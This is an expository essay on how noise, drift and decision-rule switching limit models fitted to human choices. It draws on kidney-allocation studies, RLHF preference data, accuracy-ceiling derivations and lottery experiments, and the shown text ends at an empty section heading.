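# How reliable are models of human choice when people's answers and decision rules are unstable?

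## Fitting a model to choices, and how answers can be unstable

A choice model is a formula or program fitted to a person's past choices to predict future ones. Economists and psychologists use these models to study decisions, and developers of AI systems use them to learn what people want. The models work best when a person gives the same answer each time a question is repeated and keeps using the same decision rule, but people do not always do either.

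Suppose someone must choose which of two patients gets the only available kidney. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, supports one elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three. The person picks A. Some days later the same pair comes up again among dozens of others, with the patients on opposite sides of the screen, and the person picks B. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, put this pair (with body weight and expected working hours added) to volunteers in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and many of them gave both answers. The reversal could reflect a slip, a passing mood, a change of mind or the lack of a firm view about this pair.

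### How a model learns weights from choices

The standard tool for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores. (The odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.) In the kidney studies a patient's score is a weighted sum of features, so only the differences between the two patients count. Both Boerstler's group and Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, use this form:

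ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

Here A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, and β₁ is the weight this person gives it. If s is the right-hand side, the probability of choosing A is given by the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). This probability is 1/2 when s is zero and approaches 1 as s grows.

Imagine a person who considers only two features from the opening pair, with a weight of 0.1 for each year of life gained and 1.2 for each dependent. Patient A would gain 10 fewer years than patient B but has one more dependent, so s = −1.0 + 1.2 = 0.2, and the model predicts that the person will choose A with a probability of 55%. Two independent answers from this person would differ about half the time. If A instead had 20 years to gain, 10 more than B, and still had one more dependent, s would be 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2, the probability of choosing A would be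 90%, and two answers would differ only 18% of the time.

Fitting runs the calculation backwards. A computer searches for the weights that would make the recorded choices, taken together, most probable. If the person chose A in the opening pair, the weights above give that choice a probability of 0.55. Doubling the weight on life years would make s equal to −0.8 and cut the probability to 0.31, so the answer A favours the original weights. The answer B would favour the doubled weight, which gives it a probability of 0.69 rather than 0.45. If the data contain only one answer of each kind, the best fit has s at exactly zero, so the model gives A and B equal probability, as it would for a close call. Other choices by the same person will also affect the weights, but contradictory answers to the same pair always pull s towards zero, whatever caused the contradiction.

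The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. Multiplying both weights by ten leaves the person's trade-off between years and dependents unchanged, but raises the probability of A in the opening pair from 55% to 88%. Larger weights therefore describe someone who chooses more consistently.

All this assumes that the person chooses by a weighted sum of the options' features. That is only one possible decision rule, which is a way of turning features into a choice. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation, who described several others. One participant compared years of life gained first, and considered dependents only if the years were close. Others gave each patient points. Half of the 20 used cut-offs or otherwise didn't count a feature in proportion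 to its amount, for instance by asking whether a patient had any dependents but not how many.

The formula above cannot represent a cut-off of that last kind. A person who uses one sees no difference between two dependents and one, but may decide based on the difference between one and none. The feature difference is 1 in both cases, so a linear model has to treat them alike. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the decision into two stages. The person first edits each feature, perhaps by ignoring it or applying a threshold, and then combines the edited features. They may combine them by counting the features in each patient's favour (tallying), relying on the most prominent feature, or using the Bradley-Terry formula.

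### Four sources of instability

Response noise is random error added after a person has valued the options, so it reverses close choices most often. It includes lapses of attention and mistakes in mental arithmetic. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulates response noise by adding a random number from a normal distribution to the difference between the two options' scores. The sign of the total decides the answer. If the number came from a logistic distribution instead, the choice probabilities would follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with fixed weights therefore already allows for response noise, but for no other kind of instability.

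Preference noise is random variation in the weights themselves from one question to the next. Someone who has just spoken to an ageing parent may give more weight to dependents for the next question or two. In *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, a paper on choices between gambles, Bhatia and Loomes (2017) argue that response noise and preference noise are usually both present. Their best evidence comes from pairs in which one option is plainly better in every respect. People occasionally choose the worse option, which preference noise alone can't explain, because an option that is worse on every feature loses whatever the weights. But they choose it far less often than response noise alone would predict.

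The two kinds of noise also have different effects when the gaps on both sides grow together. If the gaps in the opening pair double, to 20 years against two dependents, s rises from 0.2 to 0.4. An error of fixed typical size then overturns the choice less often, but a shift in the weights is as likely to overturn it as before, because doubling the gaps also doubles the shift's effect.

Drift is a gradual change in the weights over time. A participant might care slightly less about dependents at each session after seeing many patients who have them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, some people relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues note that this could reflect either tiredness or a preference that was becoming stable.

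Rule switching means moving between distinct decision rules, once or repeatedly. The 2024 simulations include simulated people who weigh every feature up to a certain question and then use only one, and others who adopt an entirely new set of weights overnight. Real cases appeared in the interviews, where four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their reasons. One had ruled out working hours but then found that they affected the decision as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter".

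Each of the four can produce the reversal in the opening example. The table uses the same invented person, for whom a positive s means A and a negative s means B.

| Source | First occasion: A | Second occasion: B |
|---|---|---|
| Response noise | s = 0.2, plus an error of 0.1 | s = 0.2, plus an error of −0.5 |
| Preference noise | Weight on dependents happens to be 1.3, so s = 0.3 | Weight happens to be 0.7, so s = −0.3 |
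| Drift | Weight is 1.2 in the first session, so s = 0.2 | Weight has slipped to 0.8 by the fifth, so s = −0.2 |
| Rule switching | Person weighs years against dependents, s = 0.2 | Person now looks at years of life only |

An observer sees A and then B in every row. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those two answers also gives the same result in every row, close to even odds, but the best forecast of a third answer differs. It is still A, by a narrow margin, under response noise, and B, with near certainty, after a lasting switch to years of life. More answers help, especially if some come minutes apart and others days apart, but they may not be enough. Keswani and colleagues, who had up to five sessions from each participant, conclude that one can seldom tell from choices alone why a particular individual changed.

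### Unstable answers, unstable rules and other people

Instability in one person's answers is different from disagreement between people. Pooled over all participants and sessions, 53% of answers to the opening pair favored Patient A, but the average participant gave their own more frequent answer 86% of the time. A model fitted to the pooled answers would treat the choice as close to random, even though most individuals had a fairly definite view. Sometimes people disagree because the question is open to different readings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on the data used to train language models, that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. These annotators will keep disagreeing with each other, though each may be perfectly consistent.

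Even then, an unstable answer does not imply an unstable rule. Boerstler and colleagues describe someone who is indifferent between two patients with nearly equal scores. That person may choose A one day and B the next while consistently following the policy that either will do when the scores are this close. They add that the choice still matters to the patients, so a system that assists with such decisions should know when its user is indifferent. In a milder case, an annotator picks one answer over another 75% of the time. Ghafouri's group regard this as a measurable weak preference that is defensible to train on, provided that the annotator has a preference at all and the variation does not come from the wording or the order of presentation. In a Bradley-Terry model, a 75% rate corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1.

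Conversely, a person can change rules completely without changing a single answer if the questions are easy. For example, if Patient A has both more years to gain and more dependents than the other patient, a person will choose A whether they weigh both features, count how many favor each patient, or look only at years. Repeating easy questions is therefore a poor way to test whether a person's rule has stayed the same.

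A more radical possibility is that people had no settled preference to begin with. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed two decades of experiments in which equivalent ways of asking produced different orderings, and concluded that people often construct a preference while answering rather than read it off a "master list". In a study at a Las Vegas casino, participants chose a bet with a likely modest win and one with an unlikely large win about equally often, yet put the higher selling price on the unlikely win about 88% of the time. If Slovic is right, a fitted model may have no fixed weights to recover, and a reversal need not be a mistake. However, those experiments changed the way of asking, from choosing to pricing, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when the same question is repeated. The reversals also disappeared in some markets with repetition,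 feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

### Testing a model and putting it to use

A flexible enough model can reproduce all the choices used to fit it, including the slips. So the usual test is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on choices not used for fitting. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to 80% of each participant's answers and tested it on the remaining 20%. For someone who answered 60 questions in each of five sessions, that means 240 answers for fitting and 60 for testing. If the model predicted 48 of those 60 correctly, its accuracy would be 80%.

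The choice of which answers to hold out affects what the test measures. If they come from the same sessions as the rest, the model has been fitted to answers that reflect the weights the person was using at the time, so drift lowers its measured accuracy very little. If they all come from later sessions, the test also measures how well the earlier weights still predict the person's choices. A prediction may also be wrong because the person answers inconsistently, which is why there is an accuracy ceiling. If a person chooses A only 55% of the time, no model can be expected to predict their answer to that question correctly more often than that.

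Developers use the same formula to train language models. Preference data are recorded human judgments of which output is better, or how good an output is. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is typically a neural network that scores each output, in place of the weighted sum of patient features, and training adjusts it until differences in score match the recorded choices. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, so that the preferred output becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The change in an output's probability since training began serves as its score.

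Keswani and colleagues observe that both methods assume that preferences are stable. If an annotator would have reversed an answer the next morning, it still goes into the data as a label like any other. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the assumption is reasonable for many comparisons, where one output is clearly better than the other, but they doubt it for judgments of harmfulness, political neutrality or emotional support, on which an annotator may be forming a view for the first time.

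## Theory and simulation: how noise and change limit a fitted model

For a single question, the accuracy ceiling is the probability p that the person gives their usual answer. Predicting the other answer some of the time would not improve a model's accuracy unless the model could identify in advance when the person would give it. For a whole test, the ceiling is the average of p over its questions.

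The ceiling depends on the questions as well as the person. For the invented person who weighs life years against dependents, p was 55% for the opening pair and 90% for the easier one. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of question would have a ceiling of 72.5%, and a test of only the easier kind would have a ceiling of 90%, so the same model of the same person could score very differently on the two tests. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) makes the same point about economic theories of behaviour. Because outcomes contain intrinsic noise, a theory's accuracy means little until we know the best accuracy the problem permits. The paper approximates that best accuracy with a lookup table of how people responded to each exact question.

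### Estimating the ceiling from repeated questions

Nobody can observe p directly, but researchers can ask each question twice and count how often the two answers match. Call this test-retest agreement T. If errors on the two occasions are independent, both answers are the usual one with probability p², and both are the unusual one with probability (1 − p)². So

T = p² + (1 − p)²

and, solving for p,

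p = 1/2 + √(2T − 1)/2.

For example, if T is 0.80 and p is the same for every question, the ceiling is 88.7%. The ceiling is higher than T because a slip on either occasion can cause a mismatch on retest, whereas a model that always predicts the usual answer adds no slips of its own.

But p usually differs between questions. Suppose a person always gives the same answer to 60% of the questions and in effect tosses a coin on the other 40%. Agreement is again 80%, since the coin tosses match half the time, but now the ceiling is also 80%. These two cases give the highest and lowest possible ceilings for this level of agreement. For any one question, p − T equals (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is never negative when p is at least 1/2, so the ceiling cannot be lower than T. It also cannot exceed the value given by the square-root formula, because that formula's curve flattens as T rises, and averaging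 over questions with different values of p gives a point below such a curve. If we know only that T is 0.80, the ceiling could be anywhere from 80% to about 89%.

Machine-learning researchers know these bounds from a result by Cover and Hart about the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar past example. Given unlimited data, that example is practically identical to the new one, so its label amounts to a second answer to the same question. The method's error rate then corresponds to 1 − T. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses the bound to warn developers, before they train an expensive model, when their data are too noisy for the accuracy they want. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) uses it to estimate the best accuracy an eavesdropper could achieve in identifying the websites someone visits.

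If a simulated twin gave each answer with exactly the person's own probabilities, it would match the person only as often as the person matches themselves, which is the test-retest agreement, T. A model can score higher by always giving the person's usual answer, so T is a benchmark that a good model may exceed.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compares language-model simulations of 1,052 American adults with those people's real answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The benchmark is how often participants repeated their own answers after two weeks, which was 79.5% of the time. Simulations that drew on each person's interview and survey answers matched that person's answers 72.8% of the time, and a model also trained on other participants'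 answers to the same questions reached 75.2%.

Many of those questions have more than two options. The lower bound still holds for them, and the ceiling is at most √T, because T cannot be smaller than p². The ceiling for these questions is therefore between 79.5% and about 89%, and the better model was between 4 and 14 points short of it. These figures assume that errors were independent and nobody's views changed during the two weeks. People who remember their first answer will repeat it too often, which makes the estimated ceiling too high. A real change of view between the two occasions makes the estimate too low for a model that predicts answers on one occasion only.

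Researchers also estimate ceilings from disagreement between people, which requires the same care. For *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences about AI-generated graphic design, five raters compared each pair of designs, and on average 74.1% of them voted with the majority. The paper calls this the natural upper bound for a model, but adds that a model can exceed it by committing to an answer where a typical rater would waver. This is possible because the model's task is to predict the majority, while the 74.1% limits only how often one can predict a single rater's vote.

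Small panels also make the ceiling look higher than it is. If all five raters tossed coins, the majority would contain 69% of the votes on average, though nobody could expect to predict more than half of them. Likewise, a person who answered the same question ten times by tossing a coin would appear to have a usual answer, given about 62% of the time on average. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, one to estimate the ceiling and one to test the model. If a model still scores clearly above the ceiling, the paper's rule is to suspect an underestimated ceiling, leaked test answers or a mismatch in method before calling the model superhuman. Sifar and Srivastava, in *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior*, are similarly suspicious of recent models of choices between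 gambles, which they consider more precise than such noisy preferences should allow.

### Random flips lower the score and shrink the weights

Noise affects both the answers used to test a model and the answers used to fit it. Testing is the simpler case. Suppose a model has true accuracy a, meaning that it predicts the answer the person would give without slips with that frequency, and suppose random error reverses a fraction e of the recorded answers. The model gets credit for a right prediction when the answer is intact, and for a wrong prediction when the answer is flipped:

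measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a true accuracy of a = 0.90 and a flip rate of e = 0.15, the measured accuracy is 76.5% plus 1.5%, or 78%. Even a perfect model would score only 85%. Renggli and colleagues cite a theorem that, for two options, gives the same relation for the best achievable error rate. Solving the formula for a gives the true accuracy from the measured one, but the result is sensitive to e. A measured 78% implies a true accuracy of 85% if the flip rate is 10%, and nearly 97% if it is 20%.

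The gap between accuracy on noisy labels and accuracy on true labels also appears in experiments where researchers generated the data and so know the true labels. In *Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), a linear model trained with 10% wrong labels was right about 90% of the time on the noisy labels and almost 99% of the time on the true ones. The label errors came from a logistic distribution, as the model assumed. With other kinds of error, the model's accuracy was lower, by about five points in the worst case.

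Flips in the fitting data make the weights smaller. If a person would choose A with probability q before any flips, and the flip rate is e, the recorded share of A is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e. With a flip rate of 15%, this share stays between 15% and 85%, however strongly the person prefers one patient. The table shows the effect on the log-odds, which in a Bradley-Terry model equal the difference in scores.

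| Score difference without flips | Chance of choosing A | Recorded share of A with 15% flips | Log-odds implied by the recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 53% | 0.14 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 78% | 1.27 |
| 5.0 | 99% | 85% | 1.70 |

The log-odds shrink to 70% of their original size for close choices and to about a third for very easy ones. A Bradley-Terry model with fixed weights cannot shrink them by different amounts, so fitting it gives a compromise in which all the weights are smaller. *Robust Neural Network Classification via Double Regularisation* (Zetterqvist, Jörnsten and Jonasson, 2021) proves that, under mild conditions, wrong labels always make logistic regression with a single feature underestimate the slope. More data of the same kind does not correct this.

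Smaller weights need not change which choices the model predicts. If flips cut both of the invented person's weights to 60% of their size, one dependent is still worth 12 life years, so the model predicts the same choice for every pair, but with less confidence. That lower confidence is right for predicting the recorded answers, but it understates how much the person cares.

The reason is easiest to see in a simple method that uses average feature differences as weights. Suppose that, on average, the patients a person chose would gain 4 more years and had 0.5 more dependents than those the person rejected. The method takes 4 and 0.5 as the weights. A flipped answer enters the average with its sign reversed, so with a 15% flip rate the expected weights are 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 times the old ones, or 2.8 and 0.35. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves that, given enough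 data, this method's predictions stay the same for any random flip rate below 50%.

When answers are randomly flipped, a Bradley-Terry fit recovers the exact direction of the weights only under certain conditions on the features. The probability of choosing A still rises with the same score, but along a flatter curve than the logistic one the model assumes. Building on work by Li and Duan, Chang (2014) shows in *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* that a fit with the wrong curve can still recover weights proportional to the true ones if the features are normally distributed. In one simulation, the true weights were 1, 1, −2, 0 and 0. Ordinary linear regression on the yes-or-no outcomes gave weights less than a fifth of that size, but after rescaling, the average errors were only about 0.05 or less. Chang's theorems cover symmetric curves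 that run from 0 to 1, so they do not apply to a curve flattened by flips. However, *Score estimation in the monotone single index model* (2017) describes ways to estimate the direction for any rising curve, provided that the features have an elliptically symmetric distribution, a family that includes the normal. Numbers of dependents or past crimes do not follow such a distribution, so a model fitted to choices between kidney patients should recover the direction only approximately.

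In the averaging method, flips also reduce the signal to 70% while the random scatter between answers stays about the same, so it takes roughly twice as many answers (1/0.7² ≈ 2) to establish the direction equally well. Errors that depend on the features can also change the direction. If tired participants skip the last feature on the list, and the list always has the same order, the weight on that feature will shrink more than the others.

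Preference noise can also distort a fitted model's estimates in subtler ways. Bhatia and Loomes considered a choice between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, made by someone for whom an amount x has the value x to the power 0.9. An exponent below 1 means that the person is slightly averse to risk and should usually take the $5. They then let the exponent vary randomly by up to 0.5 in either direction and added response noise. The simulated person now took the gamble 53% of the time. At the highest exponent (1.4), the gamble is worth about 3 units more than the $5, but at the lowest (0.4), the $5 is worth only about 0.6 units more than the gamble, so response noise reverses the cautious choices more often. When Bhatia and Loomes fitted a model that allowed only for response noise to choices between many gambles, the estimates were too risk averse for risk-neutral people and not risk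 averse enough for very risk-averse people. This distortion doesn't arise in the kidney model, because a patient's score changes in proportion to the weights, so symmetric variation in the weights doesn't change the person's usual choice.

### When the decision rule changes

A person who applies decision rules without error can still be hard to predict. Suppose someone has two rules that agree on 75% of questions and uses each rule half the time. A single model can be right about all the questions on which the rules agree, but on the remaining 25%, any prediction will be right half the time. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 75% + 12.5% = 87.5%. If the person used one rule 80% of the time, the limit would rise to 95%.

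How much of this loss is avoidable depends on when the switches happen. If the person switches once, halfway through the data, the highest possible scores are as follows.

| Answers used for fitting | Answers used for testing | Highest accuracy of a single model |
|---|---|---|
| First half | Held out from the first half | 100% |
| First half | Second half | 75% |
| Both halves | Held out from both halves | 87.5% |
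| Second half | Later answers under the new rule | 100% |

A developer who pools all the answers and tests the model on a random held-out fifth will measure at most 87.5% accuracy, and may attribute the shortfall to noise. But a model fitted only to the answers after the switch could predict the person perfectly. If the person instead chooses between the two rules separately for each question, fitting the model to a different selection of past answers will not raise the maximum accuracy.

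For a linear rule, the angle between the old and new weights determines what share of a person's answers changes. This assumes that all features are on a common scale and that the differences between patients are spread evenly in every direction. With two features, each question is a point on a plane, and a straight line through the centre separates the questions on which the person chooses A from those on which they choose B. If the weights turn by some angle, the line turns with them and sweeps over two opposite wedges. The person's answers change for the questions inside these wedges, which together make up a share of the plane equal to the angle divided by 180 degrees. A turn of 18 degrees therefore changes 10% of answers, and a turn of 90 degrees changes half. The result is the same with more than two features, because only the plane that contains the old and new weights matters.

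If someone weighs two features equally, halving one weight turns their weight vector by about 18 degrees. Dropping that feature instead turns it by 45 degrees and changes 25% of answers. The rule that weighs both features equally and the rule that uses only one therefore agree on 75% of questions.

By the same geometry, drift may be hard to detect in pooled data. Suppose a person's weights turn steadily by 18 degrees over a study. A model fitted to all the answers will be near the middle of the path, never more than 9 degrees from the person's current weights, and will be wrong only 2.5% of the time on average. A model fitted at the start and used at the end will be wrong 10% of the time.

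Noise and change together can also hide a model's room for improvement. Suppose a model's weights are 18 degrees out of date and the person reverses 15% of their answers at random. The model's true accuracy is 90% and its measured accuracy is 78%, as in the earlier calculation. The person's test-retest agreement is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. Because the model matches the person's answers more often than the person does on a retest, a developer might conclude that the model cannot be improved. But a model with up-to-date weights would score 85%.

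### Why unordered answers cannot reveal a switch

Suppose two rules give different answers, A and B, to the same question, and a person asked it ten times answers AAAAABBBBB. A lasting switch between the rules halfway through would produce this sequence. Coin tosses could too, but only 2 of the 252 ways to arrange five As and five Bs change letter only once, so the sequence is good evidence of a switch. Shuffling the answers or storing only the totals removes that evidence, because both explanations fit five As and five Bs equally well.

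The problem also arises when questions are not repeated exactly. At most, a large unordered set of choices shows how often a person gives each answer to each question. A person who switches between two rules always chooses the option that both rules favour, and gives a mixture of answers where the rules differ. A person with one rule, and an error rate that varies from question to question, can have exactly the same frequencies, so no amount of unordered data can distinguish the two.

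Assuming a particular form of noise can help an analyst separate response noise from other causes of reversals. In a Bradley-Terry model, for example, errors should be rare when two options' scores are far apart, so frequent reversals on such a pair would suggest something other than response noise. But the scores come from a model fitted to the same mixed answers. When two linear rules disagree, the disputed questions lie in the wedges between their lines, and a compromise model's line runs through the middle of those wedges. The questions on which the person switched will therefore tend to look like close calls, where response noise is also most common.

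Recording the order of answers, or at least which answers came from the same session, helps detect a lasting switch between rules, because the switch changes many answers at about the same time on questions where the rules disagree. Hidden-state models, which use the sequence to infer when a person probably changed rule, need each rule to last for several questions. If a person picks a rule at random for each question, the result is a form of preference noise with only two possible sets of weights, and the order adds no information.

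Some methods for cleaning noisy data have the same problem. Zetterqvist and colleagues discount answers that fit the model badly, and show that this recovers the weights that error-free data would have given, under stronger assumptions than in their proof of shrinkage. This is useful if the badly fitting answers are slips, but if they are the first few answers under a new rule, the method discounts the most up-to-date evidence about the person.

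### Choosing questions adaptively in simulations

These derivations mostly assume plenty of answers, but a real participant may answer only a few dozen questions. Active learning is meant to get more information from those questions by choosing each one based on the answers so far. Keswani and colleagues (2024) used simulations to test whether this still works when preferences change, when the model has the wrong form and when the answers are noisy.

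Most of the simulated people, or agents, scored each patient by a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features, with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. Each agent answered between 5 and 50 comparisons. The researchers fitted a linear model to those answers and used it to predict the agent's choices in 1,000 new comparisons. They averaged each result over 50 agents.

They compared random questions with two adaptive methods. The version-space method selects, from 1,000 candidate pairs, the one whose two patients have the closest scores under the current model. The Bayesian method tracks a range of plausible weights and selects the question whose answer should reduce that range most. It favors pairs for which different plausible weights give different, confident predictions. If the two patients have close scores under all plausible weights, the answer would be nearly random whichever weights were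 right, and would do little to narrow the range. With stable, noise-free, linear agents, both adaptive methods beat random questions in every setting.

#### Changing preferences

Keswani and colleagues then had agents change their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some agents kept only their most important feature, and others kept a single feature chosen at random. A third group switched from using one feature to using all of them, and a fourth replaced all their weights with new random ones.

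With five features, the Bayesian method often recovered well. When agents switched to using only their top feature at question 10, it was ahead of random questions again within ten more questions on average. When agents replaced all their weights, it took up to 20 more questions. The version-space method recovered more slowly. With ten features and a change at question 20 or 30, both adaptive methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the run when agents switched to their top feature, and results were similar when agents replaced all their weights. Both methods choose questions based on earlier answers, so a late change leaves them with more outdated answers and fewer questions in which to recover.

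The size of the change mattered too. Both adaptive methods stayed useful when agents went from using all their features to the top four, or from four to all. A rough geometric explanation is that a smaller change turns the weight vector less and so changes fewer answers. With ten random weights, keeping only the largest four turns the vector by about 30 degrees and changes a sixth of all answers. Keeping only the largest one turns it by about 60 degrees and changes a third, while a completely new set of weights changes half on average.

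Keswani and colleagues suggest that a developer who expects early answers to be unstable could discard some of them or give recent answers more weight. This helps only if the developer knows roughly what kind of instability to expect. If a person's early answers are already stable, discarding them wastes data.

#### A model of the wrong form

In another set of simulations, the agents were consistent, but the linear model could not represent their rules. Some agents used short decision trees, which apply a series of tests, such as whether a patient is over 50. Others let features interact, for instance by giving dependents more weight when the patient is young. A third group used features that were not included in the model.

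A missing feature can limit a model's accuracy even when there is plenty of data. Suppose a person gives equal weight to two unrelated features, but the model includes only one of them. By the 45-degree calculation above, the model's accuracy cannot exceed 75%, however many answers it is fitted to. The person's answers would also look noisy, because two pairs that are identical on the included feature could get different answers. But if the whole question were repeated exactly, the person would always give the same answer, so test-retest agreement would be 100%. Low accuracy with high test-retest agreement therefore suggests a poor model or too few answers, rather than random error.

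In the simulations, accuracy and the advantage of adaptive questions both fell as the number of missing features or interactions rose. When there were far fewer interactions than features, both adaptive methods could still beat random questions after 30 comparisons. With decision trees, the Bayesian method was only marginally better than random questions when there were many features, and neither adaptive method had an advantage when there were few. An adaptive method searches for the questions that best separate one linear rule from another, and those questions may not reveal a rule that isn't linear.

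#### Noisy answers

Response noise harmed active learning less than preference noise did. The Bayesian method did better than random questions even at high levels of response noise, and at one such level it did so after only 20 comparisons. The version-space method lost its advantage as response noise increased. Under preference noise, where agents drew new weights around a fixed average for every question, neither adaptive method did better than random questions at almost every noise level. When the noise decreased as the agent answered more questions, active learning did much better under response noise, but under preference noise it still helped only when the noise was small.

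Part of this contrast may come from the amount of noise rather than the kind. Keswani and colleagues set the level of both kinds with a parameter called σ. For response noise, σ is the standard deviation of the error added to the difference between two patients' scores. For preference noise, σ controls the variation in the weights, which the agent multiplies by the differences between patients on features that range from 1 to 10. If the feature values are spread evenly over that range, preference noise with σ = 1 changes the score difference by a standard deviation of about 4 on average, four times as much as response noise with the same σ. The agents with preference noise were therefore much less consistent at the same σ.

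There is probably also a real difference, because wider gaps between the patients protect against response noise but not against preference noise. Choosing pairs with large differences on several features therefore helps an adaptive method only with response noise.

#### What simulated agents leave out

The simulations show which kinds of instability can make active learning fail, but not how common each kind is in people or whether people change in the ways the researchers programmed. All the simulated agents used linear or tree-based rules, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that human moral preferences can be more complex. They also tested the problems one at a time, except in the runs where noise declined, whereas a real person might change rules, make slips and use a feature the model lacks, all in the same session.

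An agent also follows its programmed rule on the fiftieth question regardless of the first 49, whereas earlier questions may affect a person's later answers. The version-space method deliberately asks about close calls, and Keswani and colleagues later found, with 404 human participants, that people were less stable on pairs that were difficult according to their own weights. A long run of such pairs could also tire people or make them rethink their rule, so adaptive questions might cause some of the instability that makes the method less reliable. Testing this would require giving adaptive questions to some people and random ones to others. Keswani and colleagues recommend such a study but describe it as expensive and slow.

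## Test-retest experiments: how often people reverse a choice

Researchers measure how unstable people's choices are by asking the same person the same question more than once. The reversal rate is the share of repeated questions on which the two answers differ, or one minus the test-retest agreement. Someone who chose between two options by tossing a coin each time would have a reversal rate of 50% on average, so a rate of 25% is half of what chance would produce.

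Some researchers ask each question three times and report the share of people who changed their answer at least once. For a question with two options, the reversal rate is two-thirds of that share. If the three answers are not all the same, one differs from the other two, so two of the three possible pairs disagree.

### Choices between lotteries

Researchers have studied repeated choices between gambles since at least 1951, when Mosteller and Nogee found that people were less consistent if the two gambles were close in value. Many later studies, including Hey and Orme (1994), found similar instability. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) reviews this work and adds an experiment showing which questions cause most of the reversals.

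Eighty students in Los Angeles chose between pairs of lotteries, each with four equally likely payouts in tokens worth five cents. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid only for that one, so students could not build a portfolio of winnings across rounds. Each of ten questions came up three times in the same form, with other questions in between, and nobody told the students in advance about the repeats.

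In four of the ten questions, neither lottery was obviously better. In one of these, students chose between a lottery with a 75% chance of 38 tokens and a 25% chance of 77, and a lottery with an even chance of 16 or 94. On each of these four hard questions, between 39% and 51% of students changed their answer, which corresponds to reversal rates of 26% to 34%. In the other six questions, one lottery was clearly better, and at most 6% of students changed their answer. Nine in ten students changed their answer to at least one of the ten questions.

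Practice makes some people more consistent. Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, found that the noise in such choices faded with repetition for some participants but not for others. Spicer and Sanborn (2024) also found that repeated choices between gambles became more consistent. They controlled the order of questions in two experiments, suspecting that changes in order might cause some of the reversals, but this made no difference. *Repeated experience and consistent risk preferences* (2023) reports less noise after repeated exposure to two standard risk-aversion tasks. A model fitted only to someone's first few answers may therefore overstate how noisy that person's later choices will be.

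### Deliberate reversals

In a later part of their experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked seven of the questions again, three times in a row, and told the students in advance. The students had little chance to forget their previous answer, yet 71% changed at least one. The average reversal rate on the hard questions was about 27%, compared with about 30% when the repeats were far apart.

Of the 52 students who changed an answer in this part and whose explanations the coders agreed on, 41 said they had done it on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify. Six had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and nobody reported a mistake. The response times fit this account. On hard questions, students took a median of seven seconds on the first of the three rounds and two seconds on each of the others, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. 29% of students gave up a token at least once to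 let the computer toss a coin between the two lotteries.

Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, students have no reason to switch between the two lotteries. The computer pays for only one round, so a student who picks the first lottery twice and the second once has in effect a two-thirds chance of playing the first. The value of that mixture lies between the values of the two lotteries, so it cannot exceed the value of the better one. Agranov and Ortoleva favour a different theory, in which people are unsure how to value risk and judge each option by its least favourable valuation. If each lottery looks bad on a different valuation, a mixture of the two may look tolerable on both.

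They concede that their data do not rule out momentary changes of taste, if these can happen between consecutive questions that a person knows to be identical. Announcing the repeats may also have encouraged students to vary their answers. But the behaviour does not depend on small stakes or a long, dull session. When 26 students at another university answered only one of the hard questions, three times and for ten times the money, half changed their answer. In two further experiments, 34% of 47 students changed their answer about whether to receive money sooner or later, and 42% of 57 changed their answer about sharing money with two strangers.

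Deliberate randomisation does not fit any of the four sources of instability described earlier. The person makes no error, and their weights and decision rule can stay the same, because the rule is to mix. The formula that turns test-retest agreement into an accuracy ceiling also fails here, because it assumes that errors are independent. Someone who makes sure to choose each lottery at least once in three rounds has a reversal rate of 67%, higher than if they had tossed a coin each time. But their answers are partly predictable, because if they choose the same lottery in the first two rounds, they will always choose the other in the third.

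### Moral dilemmas

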